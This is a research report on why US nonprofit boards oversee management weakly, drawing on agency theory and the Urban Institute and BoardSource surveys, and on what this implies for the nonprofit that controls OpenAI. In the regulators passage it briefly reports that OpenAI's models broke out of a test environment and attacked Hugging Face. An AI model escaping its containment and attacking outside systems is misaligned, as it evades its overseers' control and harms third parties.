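# Why nonprofit boards oversee weakly: the research, and what it implies for boards that control AI companies

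## What nonprofit boards are supposed to oversee

A nonprofit corporation in the United States has a board of directors, which holds final authority over the organisation. The board hires and fires the chief executive (the most senior paid manager), approves the largest decisions and remains legally responsible for whatever it delegates. Most boards do this for charities, museums, hospitals or universities, but some do it for a business. In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, Hwang and Lund (2026) find nonprofit business in industries from beer brewing to artificial intelligence. One of their older examples is the candymaker Hershey, whose controlling trust company also manages the endowment of a school for low-income children.

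In AI the main example is OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation's stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

A nonprofit board can have final authority over an AI company, but research on nonprofit boards is mostly discouraging about how such a board would use it. In surveys, field studies and official inquiries, researchers and investigators have repeatedly found boards that check little, defer to the chief executive or focus on raising money. Whether a board that controls an AI company would have the same weaknesses depends on what causes them, which is hard to judge without knowing what boards are supposed to do and who could make them do it.

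### The directors and their duties

A large company's board usually includes some of its own managers. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) describes nonprofit boards as having few or no voting staff members, with directors who are generally substantial donors and serve without pay. Most nonprofit boards are also self-perpetuating, meaning the sitting directors choose their successors. Membership associations are an exception because their members elect the board, though *Boards as an Accountability Mechanism* (Ostrower, 2014) notes that the current board may still pick the candidates. OpenAI's foundation is unusual because, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment, all but two of its 11 directors also sit on the board of the company it controls.

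Directors owe the organisation three duties, which American law derives from trust and corporate law. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in the organisation's interest rather than their own. They may still do business with the nonprofit if they disclose the deal and the board makes sure it serves the organisation. The duty of care requires them to take part in decisions, stay informed, exercise independent judgement and give the organisation the attention a prudent person would in similar circumstances. The duty of obedience requires them to keep to the mission and obey the law.

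Oversight of management falls mainly under the duty of care, which courts enforce leniently. Peppiatt's *Searching for Optimal Governance on the Nonprofit Board* explains why in New York. Legislators there copied the nonprofit statute's wording on this duty almost verbatim from the statute for business corporations, and courts read that wording as the business judgment rule. Under that rule, judges do not review the substance of a board's decision if the board followed a reasonable process, and directors risk liability only for gross negligence or recklessness. Many nonprofits also adopt a bylaw that shields directors from liability for anything short of bad faith.

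The duty of obedience to the mission sounds more demanding, and in Peppiatt's account only nonprofit directors owe it. But a mission is hard to measure, whereas a corporate board can look at profit. OpenAI's foundation has the mission of ensuring that AI benefits all of humanity, and two conscientious directors could easily disagree about whether a given product launch does that. Peppiatt concludes that there is no effective legal way to enforce either care or obedience. The law also gives boards little guidance on how to hold an organisation to account. *Problem Boards or Board Problem*, by Chait, Ryan and Taylor in Nonprofit Quarterly, connects this gap with a lack of purpose on boards.

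### No owners and few inspectors

Directors of a business corporation enjoy the same lenient rule, but they face pressures that nonprofit directors don't. Shareholders can vote them out. The share price is a continuous public measure of how investors judge management. If the company does badly enough, an outsider can buy the shares and replace the whole board, a threat that Fama and Jensen call the "external court of last resort". Nobody can buy a nonprofit this way, because it has no shares. In most cases nobody outside the board has a vote either, so a poor board stays until its own members decide to change it.

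Donors are the closest thing a nonprofit has to owners. They can stop giving or attach conditions to their gifts, which gives them far more leverage than clients have. But they have this leverage only over an organisation that needs gifts. The OpenAI Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with $167 billion in equity and rights to shares, so a donor's threat to stop giving would presumably have little effect on it.

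Donors usually can't go to court either, because in most cases only the state attorney general has standing to sue over a breach of directors' duties. Judges let a private party sue only if the attorney general has behaved improperly or has a disabling conflict of interest. Attorneys general rarely bring duty-of-care cases. Peppiatt gives several reasons: they have more pressing work, many of them believe that directors should be left to run their charities, and the business judgment rule makes such cases very hard to win.

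State offices are also small. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016) surveyed state charity regulators and received answers from 47 offices, though its figures are now a decade old. Many states had no full-time charity regulator, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Many States Don’t Have a Full-Time Charity Regulator, Report Says*. The NonProfit Times reported that staffing had stayed flat since the Great Recession and that the offices most often pursued fundraising abuse, rather than boards that fail to supervise their chief executives. A follow-up analysis by the Urban Institute found that offices with more staff tended to do more enforcement. In 23 states, the attorney general also shares the regulation of charity fundraising with another office, usually the Secretary of State, according to *Protection and Regulation of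 Nonprofits and Charitable Assets* (2021), a handbook chapter from the National Association of Attorneys General.

At the federal level, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can revoke an organisation's tax exemption, or impose fines when a director or employee takes an excessive benefit from a transaction with the organisation. It can also negotiate a settlement that includes changes to governance. Since the 2008 tax year, the IRS has asked many more questions about governance on Form 990, the annual return that most larger tax-exempt organisations file, although the answers are self-reported. Ostrower writes that shortages of staff and money have limited how far state and federal regulators can use their powers.

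OpenAI is an exception, at least in how much attention it gets from state authorities. Before the company restructured in October 2025, the California Attorney General's Office investigated it for a year and a half and secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, according to the office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Delaware's Department of Justice, which had also approved the restructuring, then subpoenaed the company, as Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. California sued OpenAI on 16 November.

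The tools are awkward even in this case. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, which concern the conduct of the business. The suit names the foundation as a defendant, but the article describes no duty-of-care claim against the directors. The state also says it has struggled to get information. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, and engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has tested the allegations. Still, if a large state with subpoena power reports this much trouble finding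 out what happened, it would be optimistic to expect regulators to make up for an inattentive board at an ordinary charity.

### Monitoring, advice and money

Board members set policy, plan strategy, obtain resources, monitor programmes and resolve disputes, according to *What Nonprofit Executives Want and What They Get from Board Members*, a study of how closely boards match their executives' wishes. Most of this work falls into three jobs.

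Monitoring means checking what management does and achieves, and acting on the findings. It includes reviewing the accounts, evaluating the chief executive and asking whether programmes work. A board also gives advice and direction when it sets policy, helps to plan, or discusses the chief executive's ideas. Its members bring in resources by donating, asking others to donate, and lending the organisation their contacts and reputation.

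These jobs conflict. A director who helps the chief executive court donors has less time to check the accounts, and may find it harder to ask the chief executive unfriendly questions. Peppiatt argues that directors' time is so scarce that the best amount of oversight is always below the maximum, because checking takes time from work that may help the mission more. He also doubts that standard good-practice rules improve oversight much. A board that meets five times a year instead of four may simply spread the same amount of attention over more meetings.

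That is a fair point about a small legal-aid charity with a good record, but Peppiatt's own examples show its limits. He opens with two large New York nonprofits whose boards trusted long-serving executives until scandals broke in 2013. How much monitoring a board should do depends on how bad things can get while it isn't watching. A company whose products can harm people outside it probably needs a good deal more monitoring than a legal-aid charity.

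### What theory predicts

Two theories dominate the explanations of what boards do, and they lead to different expectations.

Agency theory starts from the observation that people who manage other people's money do not bear the full cost of managing it badly. Fama and Jensen divide any decision into four steps: initiation (proposing it), ratification (approving it), implementation (carrying it out), and monitoring (measuring performance and setting rewards). They call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". They hypothesise that where managers do not bear the financial consequences of their choices, the organisations that survive will be those that give decision management and decision control to different people. These organisations use a board to separate the two at the top.

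Fama and Jensen apply the argument to nonprofits. A corporation can have its own managers on the board, along with outside experts those managers nominated, because the takeover market provides a further check. A nonprofit has no takeover market, so a board of insiders and their nominees could collude to misuse donations and nobody would remove them. They argue that this explains why nonprofit boards have few insiders, choose their own new members, and have directors who give their own money or time. Directors who keep giving show other donors that they take the job of control seriously.

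Fama and Jensen base this explanation on which forms of organisation exist, inferring that those forms must control the problem well enough to survive. They show that boards have the power to ratify, monitor and dismiss, but they do not measure how often nonprofit boards use it. Their own account also gives a reason to doubt the explanation. University trustees, they write, are mainly donors and not experts in teaching or research, so they rely on information from inside the institution, such as reports from faculty senates, and on external peer review. Universities have many such channels, but in an organisation where nearly all the information reaches the board through the chief executive, equally inexpert trustees lack that protection.

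According to resource dependence theory, an organisation uses board seats to secure what it needs from outsiders, such as money, expertise, political goodwill and reputation. On this view, a wealthy donor is on the board because of their wealth, and the theory gives no particular reason to expect them to monitor anyone. Ostrower reports that some boards explicitly make membership conditional on giving or raising money, with the rule "give, get, or get off".

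Both theories predict boards full of donors, so finding donors on a board cannot settle which theory is right. It could help to know whether boards that recruit members to bring in money watch management more closely, as agency theory suggests, or less closely.

Miller-Millesen (2003) brought the theories together in *Understanding the Behavior of Nonprofit Boards of Directors*. She identified the theoretical assumptions behind the usual best-practice advice, then built a framework of the conditions that are likely to shape what a board does, both in the organisation's environment and in the organisation or the board itself. From this framework she derived hypotheses about when a board will take on certain roles over others. Roughly, she expected directors to work on funding where income is uncertain, and to monitor managers who have a lot of discretion and few others checking them. The article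 did not test these hypotheses on real boards, but offered them for others to test.

Hwang and Lund observe that nonprofit-controlled businesses survive and sometimes thrive without shareholder control, and they argue that the leading theories fail to explain why. This is a reason to doubt the pessimistic reading of agency theory, in which a company without controlling shareholders must be badly run. It doesn't show whether the boards that control these businesses monitor them well, since a firm can prosper for other reasons.

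### How researchers measure weak oversight

"Weak oversight" can mean at least three measurable things. A board may do little because its members skip meetings, spend few hours on the work, or neglect whole areas such as programme evaluation. Researchers often use "engagement" for the opposite, the time, attention and activity that directors give to board work. The people who deal with a board may also rate its performance poorly. Or the board may fail to correct bad outcomes, such as an executive's theft over many years or a failed programme.

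Studies measure oversight in different ways, and their results need not agree. A board that meets every month and reads every paper can still miss a fraud if the person committing it wrote the papers, while an organisation whose board meets twice a year can be honest and well run through luck or a good chief executive. Outcomes are also a biased measure, though they look the most solid, because investigators arrive after a disaster. Their reports cover boards that failed and leave out similar boards where no disaster happened.

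Most of the evidence on board activity and performance is self-reported and has not been checked against records. It comes from people with a stake in the organisation, usually the chief executive, whom the board is supposed to supervise. The bias could run either way. Some chief executives will flatter a board they helped to assemble, and one who prefers to be left alone may rate a passive board highly. Others will blame the board for not raising enough money.

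Survey results also depend on who is asked. For a representative sample, researchers draw organisations at random from a known population so that the results can stand for all of it. A convenience sample consists of whoever chose to answer, such as members of an association that sells board training, and they may differ from other organisations in ways that nobody can measure. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, Ostrower's national survey of over 5,100 nonprofits was the first to secure a representative sample of American charities. Its response rate was 41 percent, so some self-selection remains, and it relied on answers from executive directors, as many nonprofits call their chief executives. Random sampling does not make individual answers more accurate. It also supports conclusions only about the population sampled, and very few American charities resemble a foundation that controls an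 AI company.

The last difficulty is establishing cause. Ostrower found, for instance, that boards that had trouble recruiting new members were also less engaged. A shortage of candidates may force a board to accept people with little time to give, or capable people may decline to join a board they know to be idle. A struggling organisation might cause both problems, or a frustrated chief executive, answering both questions on the same form, might have rated the board poorly on both. The correlation fits all of these explanations, which call for different remedies. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to follow the same boards over time, or find a case where a trait such as difficulty recruiting changed for an unrelated reason, and see whether monitoring changed with it.

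## The Urban Institute's national survey of 5,115 nonprofits

The finding that boards with recruiting trouble are less engaged comes from a survey that Francie Ostrower ran in 2005 for the Urban Institute, a Washington think tank. She published the main results in *Nonprofit Governance in the United States* (2007). Most earlier researchers had used small samples from one metropolitan area, often not chosen at random, according to Herman's *Are Public Service Nonprofit Boards Meeting Their Responsibilities?* (2009). Ostrower covered the whole country and many kinds of charity, so her survey is probably the best evidence on how common weak oversight was among American nonprofits, though it is much weaker evidence on what caused it.

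### How the survey worked

Ostrower drew her sample from a database of public charities that file Form 990, which at the time meant charities with at least $25,000 in annual receipts. She left out private foundations, which are a separate legal category.

Ostrower stratified the sample by annual spending, drawing charities at random within each spending band so that she would have enough large organisations to analyse. She then weighted the answers to undo the effect of this sampling and to adjust for patterns in who failed to reply. The percentages therefore describe the charities in the database, not just those that replied.

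The questionnaire went to each organisation's chief executive, and 5,115 organisations, or 41 percent, replied. Ostrower asked how active the board was in 11 roles, on a four-point scale from "not at all active" to "very active", and how well it performed. The activity figures below therefore reflect chief executives' opinions of their boards.

### How active the boards were

The table gives the weighted results for nine of the roles. The figures for evaluating the chief executive cover only charities that pay one.

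| Board role | Very active | Performance fair or poor |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the chief executive | 54% | 26% |
| Financial oversight | 52% | 18% |
| Setting policy | 52% | 21% |
| Planning for the future | 44% | 30% |
| Monitoring programmes | 32% | 29% |
| Fundraising | 29% | 51% |
| Community relations | 27% | 36% |
| Educating the public | 23% | 42% |
| Monitoring the board itself | 17% | 51% |

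About half of boards were very active in overseeing finances and the chief executive, but fewer than a third were very active in monitoring the organisation's programmes. Twenty-four percent were not even "somewhat active" in monitoring programmes, and 45 percent were not even somewhat active in monitoring their own performance.

How weak this oversight is depends partly on how each chief executive interpreted "very active". One might use it for a board that reads the accounts every month, and another for a board that asks a few questions once a year. The programme figure also allows a more favourable reading, since three-quarters of boards were at least somewhat active. Another question leaves less room for interpretation because it concerns a specific task with a deadline. Ostrower found that 26 percent of boards did not evaluate at least once every two years whether the organisation was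 accomplishing its mission.

Only 32 percent of chief executives called their board very active in monitoring programmes, yet about 71 percent rated its performance in that role good or excellent. So at least about four in ten were satisfied with a board they did not consider very active in this role. Some of those boards may have been doing enough, but the gap is a reason not to treat a chief executive's satisfaction as evidence of oversight.

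### Whom boards recruit

Ostrower then used regressions to look for factors that distinguished the more active boards. These estimate how a board's activity in a role varies with one factor, such as a recruitment criterion, among organisations that are alike in the other measured factors, such as size, field and sources of income.

Boards that emphasised fundraising ability when choosing new members were more active in fundraising, community relations and educating the public. They were less active in monitoring programmes and setting policy. This bears on the question that agency theory and resource dependence theory left open, namely whether boards that recruit for money watch management more closely or less. For programmes the answer was less closely. For financial oversight and evaluating the chief executive, Ostrower found no significant difference in either direction. These boards don't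 seem to have been lax about everything, but they also didn't show the extra vigilance that Fama and Jensen would lead one to expect from donors. (An emphasis on fundraising ability is only a rough guide to whether the directors were donors themselves.)

Boards that emphasised friendship or acquaintance with current members when recruiting were less active in every role except fundraising, where there was no difference. A director who owes their seat to a friend may find it awkward to ask that friend hard questions, though the survey can't show that this was the reason. A shortage of candidates probably doesn't fully explain the pattern, because the regressions controlled for how hard each organisation found recruiting.

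Boards that had difficulty recruiting members tended to be less active in all 11 roles. Seventy percent of the chief executives said that finding board members was difficult, and 20 percent said it was very difficult. Ostrower noted in her 2014 paper that larger organisations had less trouble.

Other criteria were associated with more activity. Boards that looked for members willing to give time were more active in everything except trying to influence public policy. Those that looked for financial or business skills were more active in financial oversight, monitoring programmes, planning and evaluating the chief executive.

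Some of the regression results may be due to chance. Ostrower tested nearly 40 factors against 11 roles and counted a result as significant at the 5 percent level. In about 400 tests, some 20 results would pass by chance even if none of the factors mattered, and the two negative results for fundraising ability could be among them. Chance is unlikely to explain the results for friendship and recruiting difficulty because they are so consistent, but those results could still come from frustrated chief executives who rated their boards low in every role. Frustration would not easily explain the fundraising result, because the same boards scored higher in some roles and lower in others.

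The main report gives only the direction of each significant association, and the coefficients are in an online appendix. In a sample this large, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice.

Boards were more active in several roles, including financial oversight, monitoring programmes and setting policy, when the organisation's members elected at least one director. This may be because directors are more diligent when people outside the board vote on them, or because membership associations attract people who already care about how the organisation runs.

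### What the chief executive's position changes

Boards with a paid chief executive were more active than boards without one in financial oversight, evaluating the chief executive and acting as a sounding board for management. They were less active in monitoring programmes, monitoring themselves, fundraising and community relations. Ostrower suggests that a paid chief executive takes on more direct responsibility for the organisation, while the board shifts to overseeing the chief executive.

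That division of labour is sensible if the board has an independent way to judge the chief executive. For finances it often does, since 67 percent of the charities had an outside audit. Programmes seldom have such a standard check, so a board that has stopped looking at them itself may judge the chief executive's work largely from the chief executive's own account. This is an inference, because Ostrower's results do not show where directors got their information. If it is right, a board can evaluate its chief executive every year and still know little about what the organisation does.

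Boards without a paid chief executive weren't especially watchful either. Nonprofit Quarterly describes a 2010 analysis by Ostrower and Melissa Stone in which only 43 percent of these boards actively monitored programmes. Of the unpaid chief executives, 61 percent were voting members of the board, so many were rating a group they belonged to, which complicates the comparison with boards that had a paid chief executive.

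Among charities that paid their chief executive, 21 percent also gave that person a vote on the board, as business corporations commonly do. Across the whole sample, boards with a voting chief executive were less active in financial oversight, setting policy, community relations and trying to influence public policy, and they were not more active in any role. They were also less likely to have an outside audit, a written conflict-of-interest policy or a whistleblower policy.

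Ostrower concludes that nonprofits should think carefully before copying the corporate practice, which may undermine the board's stewardship. Her finding agrees with Fama and Jensen's argument for separating those who run an organisation from those who check them. But if a chief executive's vote weakens supervision, one would expect the effect to be clearest in evaluating the chief executive and monitoring programmes, and Ostrower found no significant difference in those two roles. Causation could also run the other way, since a passive board may be more willing to give its chief executive a seat. The survey could also understate any real weakness, because a chief executive who sits on the board has some reason to rate it generously.

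A chief executive can also shape a board's work without having a vote. Ostrower examined this in a follow-up on 1,862 midsize organisations from the same survey, those with annual expenses between $500,000 and $5 million. On most of their boards, the chair and the chief executive had a great deal of influence over the meeting agenda, while other directors had that much influence far less often. Boards that encouraged all their members to influence the agenda were more engaged, according to Ostrower. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Midsize Charities Urged to Set New Board Policies* (2008), she said that people often worry about boards interfering with the chief executive, but that the midsize boards were very good at avoiding this and might not be active enough in their own responsibilities.

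### Large organisations, large boards and paid directors

Some of the results go against the general picture of weak boards, or against popular ideas about how to fix them.

Larger organisations had boards that were more active in financial oversight, planning and advising management, even after Ostrower controlled for the other factors, including whether the chief executive was paid. Programme monitoring was an exception, which Ostrower mentions only in an endnote. Boards of larger organisations were less active in it, perhaps because part-time directors find a large organisation's programmes harder to follow than its accounts. This exception may matter more than the general finding for a board that controls an AI company, because the main worry about such a company is what its products do.

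Ostrower found no visible harm from larger boards, which were more active in fundraising, educating the public and trying to influence public policy, and no less active in anything else. The fundraising result agrees with a study of 400 New York City nonprofits, described in Ruvinksy's *Building a Better Board* (2005), in which members of large boards were more likely to give money. Critics had blamed oversized boards for several scandals, and staff of the Senate Finance Committee had proposed a limit of 15 members. The average board in the survey had 13.

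Paying directors is another popular remedy. Only 2 percent of the charities did so, rising to 10 percent of those with more than $40 million in expenses. Attendance at meetings averaged 77 percent on boards that paid nobody and 88 percent on boards that paid every member, and the link held after controlling for other factors. But paid boards were no more active in overseeing finances, monitoring programmes or evaluating the chief executive, and no more likely to check every two years whether the organisation was meeting its goals. Pay did not seem to bring in expertise either, since these boards were less likely to have members with a background in management, law or accounting.

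So the paid directors attended more often but apparently did no more monitoring. With so few paid boards, this is a weak test, and it doesn't rule out that pay could help. But it shows why attendance records are a poor measure of monitoring.

### Deals with directors: policy and practice

Ostrower's data on business deals between charities and their own directors allow a more concrete test of oversight. Ostrower asked about written conflict-of-interest policies, which set out how a board should make sure that such deals serve the organisation, and about approval by the other directors, which is one way to carry out such a policy.

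Over the previous two years, 21 percent of the charities had bought or rented goods, services or property from a director or a director's company. Among those with more than $40 million in annual expenses, 45 percent had. The true figures may well be higher, because 75 percent of the charities that reported no such deals did not require directors to disclose financial interests in firms that did business with the charity, so their chief executives might not have known about the deals.

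Among the largest charities that reported deals, those spending more than $40 million a year, 97 percent had a written conflict policy and 96 percent required directors to disclose their interests. But only 66 percent said that other directors had reviewed and approved the deals beforehand. If the same organisations answered both questions, at least 31 percent had a policy but did not have other directors approve the deals in advance.

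The smallest charities, those spending under $100,000, showed the opposite pattern. Only 30 percent had a written policy and 18 percent required disclosure, but in 90 percent other directors had approved the deals. Directors on a tiny board presumably already know about connections such as a treasurer's brother owning the print shop, and discuss them before placing an order.

In Nonprofit Quarterly, Ostrower argued that large organisations need their uninvolved directors to review these deals more often. Some of the gap may be innocent, since a big hospital's policy might let a staff committee clear routine purchases without board approval. Ostrower did not collect the policies themselves, and she called for research on whether they are adequate. Whatever the reason for the gap, having a policy was a bad guide to whether directors had looked at a deal.

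Experts disagreed about how much harm these deals do. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Insider Deals and Other Controversial Board Practices Persist, Study Finds* (2007), Marla Bobowick of BoardSource, a nonprofit that advises boards, defended them as a standard way for charities to save money. When directors sell to the charity well below the market rate, she said, the discount amounts to a donation. Art Taylor, who led a charity watchdog, asked why a director who wanted to be a supplier needed to stay on the board.

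The survey supports Bobowick more strongly for small charities than for large ones. Among the smallest charities with such deals, 58 percent had obtained something below market cost, compared with 24 percent of the largest. Fewer than 2 percent of all charities with deals said they had paid above market cost, though few chief executives would report that in a survey. The largest charities had the most deals, but they were the least likely to get a discount and the least likely to have other directors approve the deals first.

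Ostrower found a similar gap between policy and activity in boards whose members also sat on corporate boards. These boards were more likely to have an audit committee, a conflict policy and a whistleblower policy, but they were more active only in financial oversight. Experienced corporate directors seem to bring useful policies with them, but they won't necessarily spend more time checking whether programmes work.

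### How well the results hold up

Dan Prives, a nonprofit finance expert, objected soon after publication that small charities dominated the study. He argued that a few very large organisations account for most nonprofit activity in the United States, while nearly 85 percent of the charities that supplied data spent less than $2 million a year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported his criticism in *Board Study Slanted Too Much Toward Smaller Charities* (2007).

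Prives seems to have misread the sample. His figure matches the size distribution in Ostrower's report, where 84 percent of charities spent under $2 million and about 2 percent spent over $40 million. But those shares are almost certainly weighted to represent American charities, not the organisations that replied. The Urban Institute's *Civil Society* page counts 1,862 respondents with expenses between $500,000 and $5 million, or 36 percent of the total, but only 27 percent of charities in the published distribution fall in the wider range of $500,000 to $10 million. Midsize organisations make up about one in five American public charities, according to Pro Bono Australia's *CEO Dissatisfaction with Board Performance at Midsized NFPs*, so Ostrower's respondents included far more of them than a proportional sample would have.

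The rest of his objection is sound. A weighted average counts a volunteer group that spends $60,000 a year as much as a university hospital, and about two-thirds of the charities spent under $500,000, so the headline percentages mostly describe small organisations. Weighting charities by spending would probably raise the 52 percent for financial oversight and lower the 32 percent for monitoring programmes, because the first activity was more common among boards of larger charities and the second was less common. Even the results for the top band are weak evidence about the OpenAI Foundation. That band includes all charities with yearly expenses of $40 million or more, and it can't have contained any nearly as rich as the foundation.

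Relying on a single respondent is a more serious weakness. Ostrower argues that people tend to give answers that flatter their organisation, so her figures probably understate the problem. That seems likely for questions such as whether the board ever evaluates the mission, but less certain for ratings of board activity, because a chief executive may not see what directors do when management is out of the room.

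She also argues that any such bias should not distort comparisons between boards, since there is no reason to think it is stronger in one group than another. This is hard to accept in full, because the respondents differed in ways that could affect their answers. Some were paid and some weren't, and some had a vote on the board they were rating. To test the comparisons properly, a researcher would also need answers from directors, or minutes and other records.

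The survey is now 21 years old, and its figures for written policies are the most likely to be out of date. Those policies were already changing fast in 2005. Of the charities with a conflict-of-interest policy, 47 percent had created or revised it since 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to tighten corporate governance after the Enron scandal. In 2014 Ostrower guessed that a repeat survey might find such policies more widespread because of the IRS's new questions on Form 990. There is less reason to think that directors now spend more effort monitoring programmes, because monitoring takes time every year, while a charity can adopt a policy in an afternoon.

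Nobody seems to have repeated the survey's questions about oversight with a representative national sample. The Urban Institute has since run nationally representative surveys of public charities for its project *Nonprofit Trends and Impacts*, but these cover the sector in general. The research it lists for the project includes papers on chief executives of colour and on how women's share of board seats relates to chief executives' pay. BoardSource surveys chief executives and board chairs about governance itself, but Nonprofit Quarterly considers the results not entirely representative because the respondents had already been in touch with BoardSource.

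## BoardSource's surveys of chief executives and board chairs

BoardSource has surveyed nonprofit leaders about their boards since 1994, in a series now called Leading with Intent. Its samples are less representative than Ostrower's but much more recent, and they include board chairs as well as chief executives. BoardSource also asks how boards should spend their time, which helps in judging how much weight to give a chief executive's good grade for the board.

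The latest survey ran from June to August 2026, but the newest figures on board performance still date from 2023. BoardSource's *Overview of LWI Participants* for 2026 describes the sample and announces a brief of early findings on who sits on boards and which kinds of nonprofit took part. *What is Leading with Intent?* still presents the 2023 survey as the most recent data. The 2026 overview's only line on performance is that boards "consistently rate themselves strong in mission and fiduciary oversight" (fiduciary oversight means looking after the organisation's money and legal obligations). The 2023 overview has the same sentence word for word, so it probably isn't a result of the new survey.

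### Who answers

| Edition | Chief executives | Board chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,378 | 381 |
| 2021 (survey in 2019) | 689 | 131 |
| 2023 | 410 | 133 |

All of these are convenience samples. For the 2017 edition, BoardSource invited people who had opted in to its network. In 2026 it opened the survey to any nonprofit chief executive or board chair, and gave those who completed it a toolkit of three digital resources on governance. Nonprofit Law Blog's *2026 Leading with Intent Survey* (2026) passed the invitation on to the blog's readers. People who read a blog on nonprofit law and want a governance toolkit are presumably more interested in governance than most. It's hard to say which way this biases the results, since some will have unusually good boards and others will want help with a bad one.

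The respondents also lead larger organisations than the typical charity. In the 2026 sample of 468 charities, 29 percent had an annual income below $500,000, while about two-thirds of the charities in Ostrower's weighted figures spent less than that. Inflation since 2005 can't explain most of the gap, because even with a cutoff of $1 million, the 2026 share is only 40 percent. BoardSource excludes grantmaking foundations from these figures and plans to report on them separately.

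BoardSource's samples were not consistent from one edition to the next, so differences between editions may not reflect real trends. In 2017, BoardSource made no statistical comparisons between them. In BoardSource's *Leading with Intent 2021* (2021), 49 percent of chief executives said they lacked the right board members to establish trust with the communities they serve. *Governing Through Nonprofit Instability* (Gilmore, 2026) gives the 2023 figure as 43.5 percent. Gilmore, who directs research at BoardSource, does not present this as an improvement. The difference would fall just short of the usual test for statistical significance even if these were random samples of the same sizes. Since the respondents were volunteers, it may only mean that different people answered.

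Surveying chairs as well as chief executives ought to provide a check on both, and BoardSource lists the two perspectives among the strengths of its 2026 survey. The 2023 survey could not provide that check because its 410 chief executives and 133 chairs came from 543 different charities, so the two groups were describing different boards. The 2017 survey was better in this respect, because both the chief executive and the chair answered at 191 organisations.

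### Good grades for oversight

BoardSource's *Leading with Intent* for 2014 reports that chief executives and chairs gave their boards an average grade of 2.65, or B minus. They thought boards were better at technical tasks such as financial oversight than at setting strategy or reaching out to the community, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nonprofit CEOs Say Board Members Need to Be Better Fundraisers* (2014). Sixty percent of the chief executives said their board most needed to improve at fundraising.

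The 2023 results follow the same pattern. According to Nonprofit Law Blog's summary, boards were strongest in oversight and looking after the mission, and weak in fundraising. *Core advocates*, an Insight on Business article about nonprofits in Wisconsin's Fox Valley, reports that nearly half of the chief executives in the latest survey, presumably the 2023 one, graded their board's fundraising as "below average" or "failing".

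BoardSource describes these results as boards rating themselves, which is a little misleading. Three-quarters of the 2023 respondents were chief executives, so most of the ratings came from the people the boards supervise.

Critics are harsher about oversight. Rae (2026), in *Nonprofit Boards Are Failing the Sector. Here’s How to Fix Them*, describes boards without interest in governance, or without the skills for their fiduciary duties, as a weak link between the public and the organisations that serve it. In the Fox Valley, the Nonprofit Leadership Initiative held listening sessions with more than 200 local nonprofits. It concluded that boards were doing operational work instead of strategy and that accountability was minimal as a result. (The initiative runs training for board members, so it has some interest in that diagnosis.)

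These views conflict less than they seem to. BoardSource's finding is mainly about how oversight ranks among a board's duties, and a board can be better at oversight than at fundraising without being good at either. The chief executives in Ostrower's survey also rated their boards much higher on financial oversight than on fundraising, but only about half called their boards very active in overseeing finances.

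The two sides also seem to mean different things by oversight. BoardSource reports that boards are strong in fiduciary work, which is largely checking accounts and complying with the law. To monitor what an organisation achieves, directors also need to understand its programmes, but more than half of the chief executives in the edition of the survey that Insight on Business cited said their boards spent too little time understanding them. A board could therefore deserve a good grade for reading the accounts and still have little idea whether the organisation's work does any good. Similarly, a board that controls an AI company could follow its revenue closely but know little about how it tests its models.

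### What chief executives want more of

In the 2021 edition, 76 percent of chief executives said their boards spent too little time on fundraising, but only 24 percent said the same about financial oversight.

These figures don't show that three-quarters of boards already did enough financial oversight. A chief executive who has to meet the payroll has an obvious reason to want more help raising money, and much less reason to want more supervision. But finances may also need less extra attention than fundraising, because many charities have an outside audit and a treasurer who watches the accounts. To find out which explanation is better, a researcher would have to compare the chief executives' answers with what their boards checked.

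More than half of the chief executives wanted their boards to spend more time understanding the programmes, which suggests they don't just want to be left alone. But wanting the board to understand the programmes is slightly different from wanting it to check them. A director who knows the work well is also better at describing it to donors, and much of the advice in Insight on Business is about preparing directors to do that.

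The 2023 answers about communities suggest treating what respondents say they value with some caution. According to Gilmore, 91 percent of chief executives and 87 percent of chairs rated it important or very important for the board to understand the people the organisation serves. Only 33 percent of chief executives and 37 percent of chairs gave high priority in recruiting to knowledge of the community or experience of working with it. About 70 percent of both groups said their boards spent too little time building relationships with communities.

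BoardSource treats directors' ties to the people a charity serves mainly as a question of who has a voice in the organisation. Those ties also matter for monitoring, because directors who have them can hear about the charity's programmes from someone other than the chief executive.

### Do boards that put fundraising first neglect the rest?

A main finding of the 2021 edition was that boards which prioritise fundraising above all else do so at the expense of strategy, relevance and impact. BoardSource based this on a correlation. Chief executives who put the most weight on fundraising gave their boards lower ratings in several other areas.

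An emphasis on fundraising could have this effect by taking up directors' time, but the correlation could easily have other causes. If an organisation is running out of money, its chief executive will probably be preoccupied with fundraising, and its other problems may lower the board's ratings in all areas of its work. A chief executive who is disappointed with the board's fundraising may also rate it lower on everything else. The finding is based on the chief executive's own emphasis on fundraising, which the board may not share. "At the expense of" is a causal claim, and BoardSource acknowledges in its 2026 methodology that a survey taken at a single point in time cannot establish causes.

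Ostrower's survey is still the better evidence on this point. In it, boards that recruited members for their fundraising ability tended to monitor programmes less, but their financial oversight was not weaker. BoardSource's finding is consistent with hers but adds little evidence that fundraising causes the neglect, because both surveys relied on one person's opinion of both the board's fundraising and its oversight.

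### BoardSource's stake in the results

BoardSource (2026) says it trains nonprofit leaders and provides them with governance tools. It sells board training, so it benefits when those leaders decide that their boards need help.

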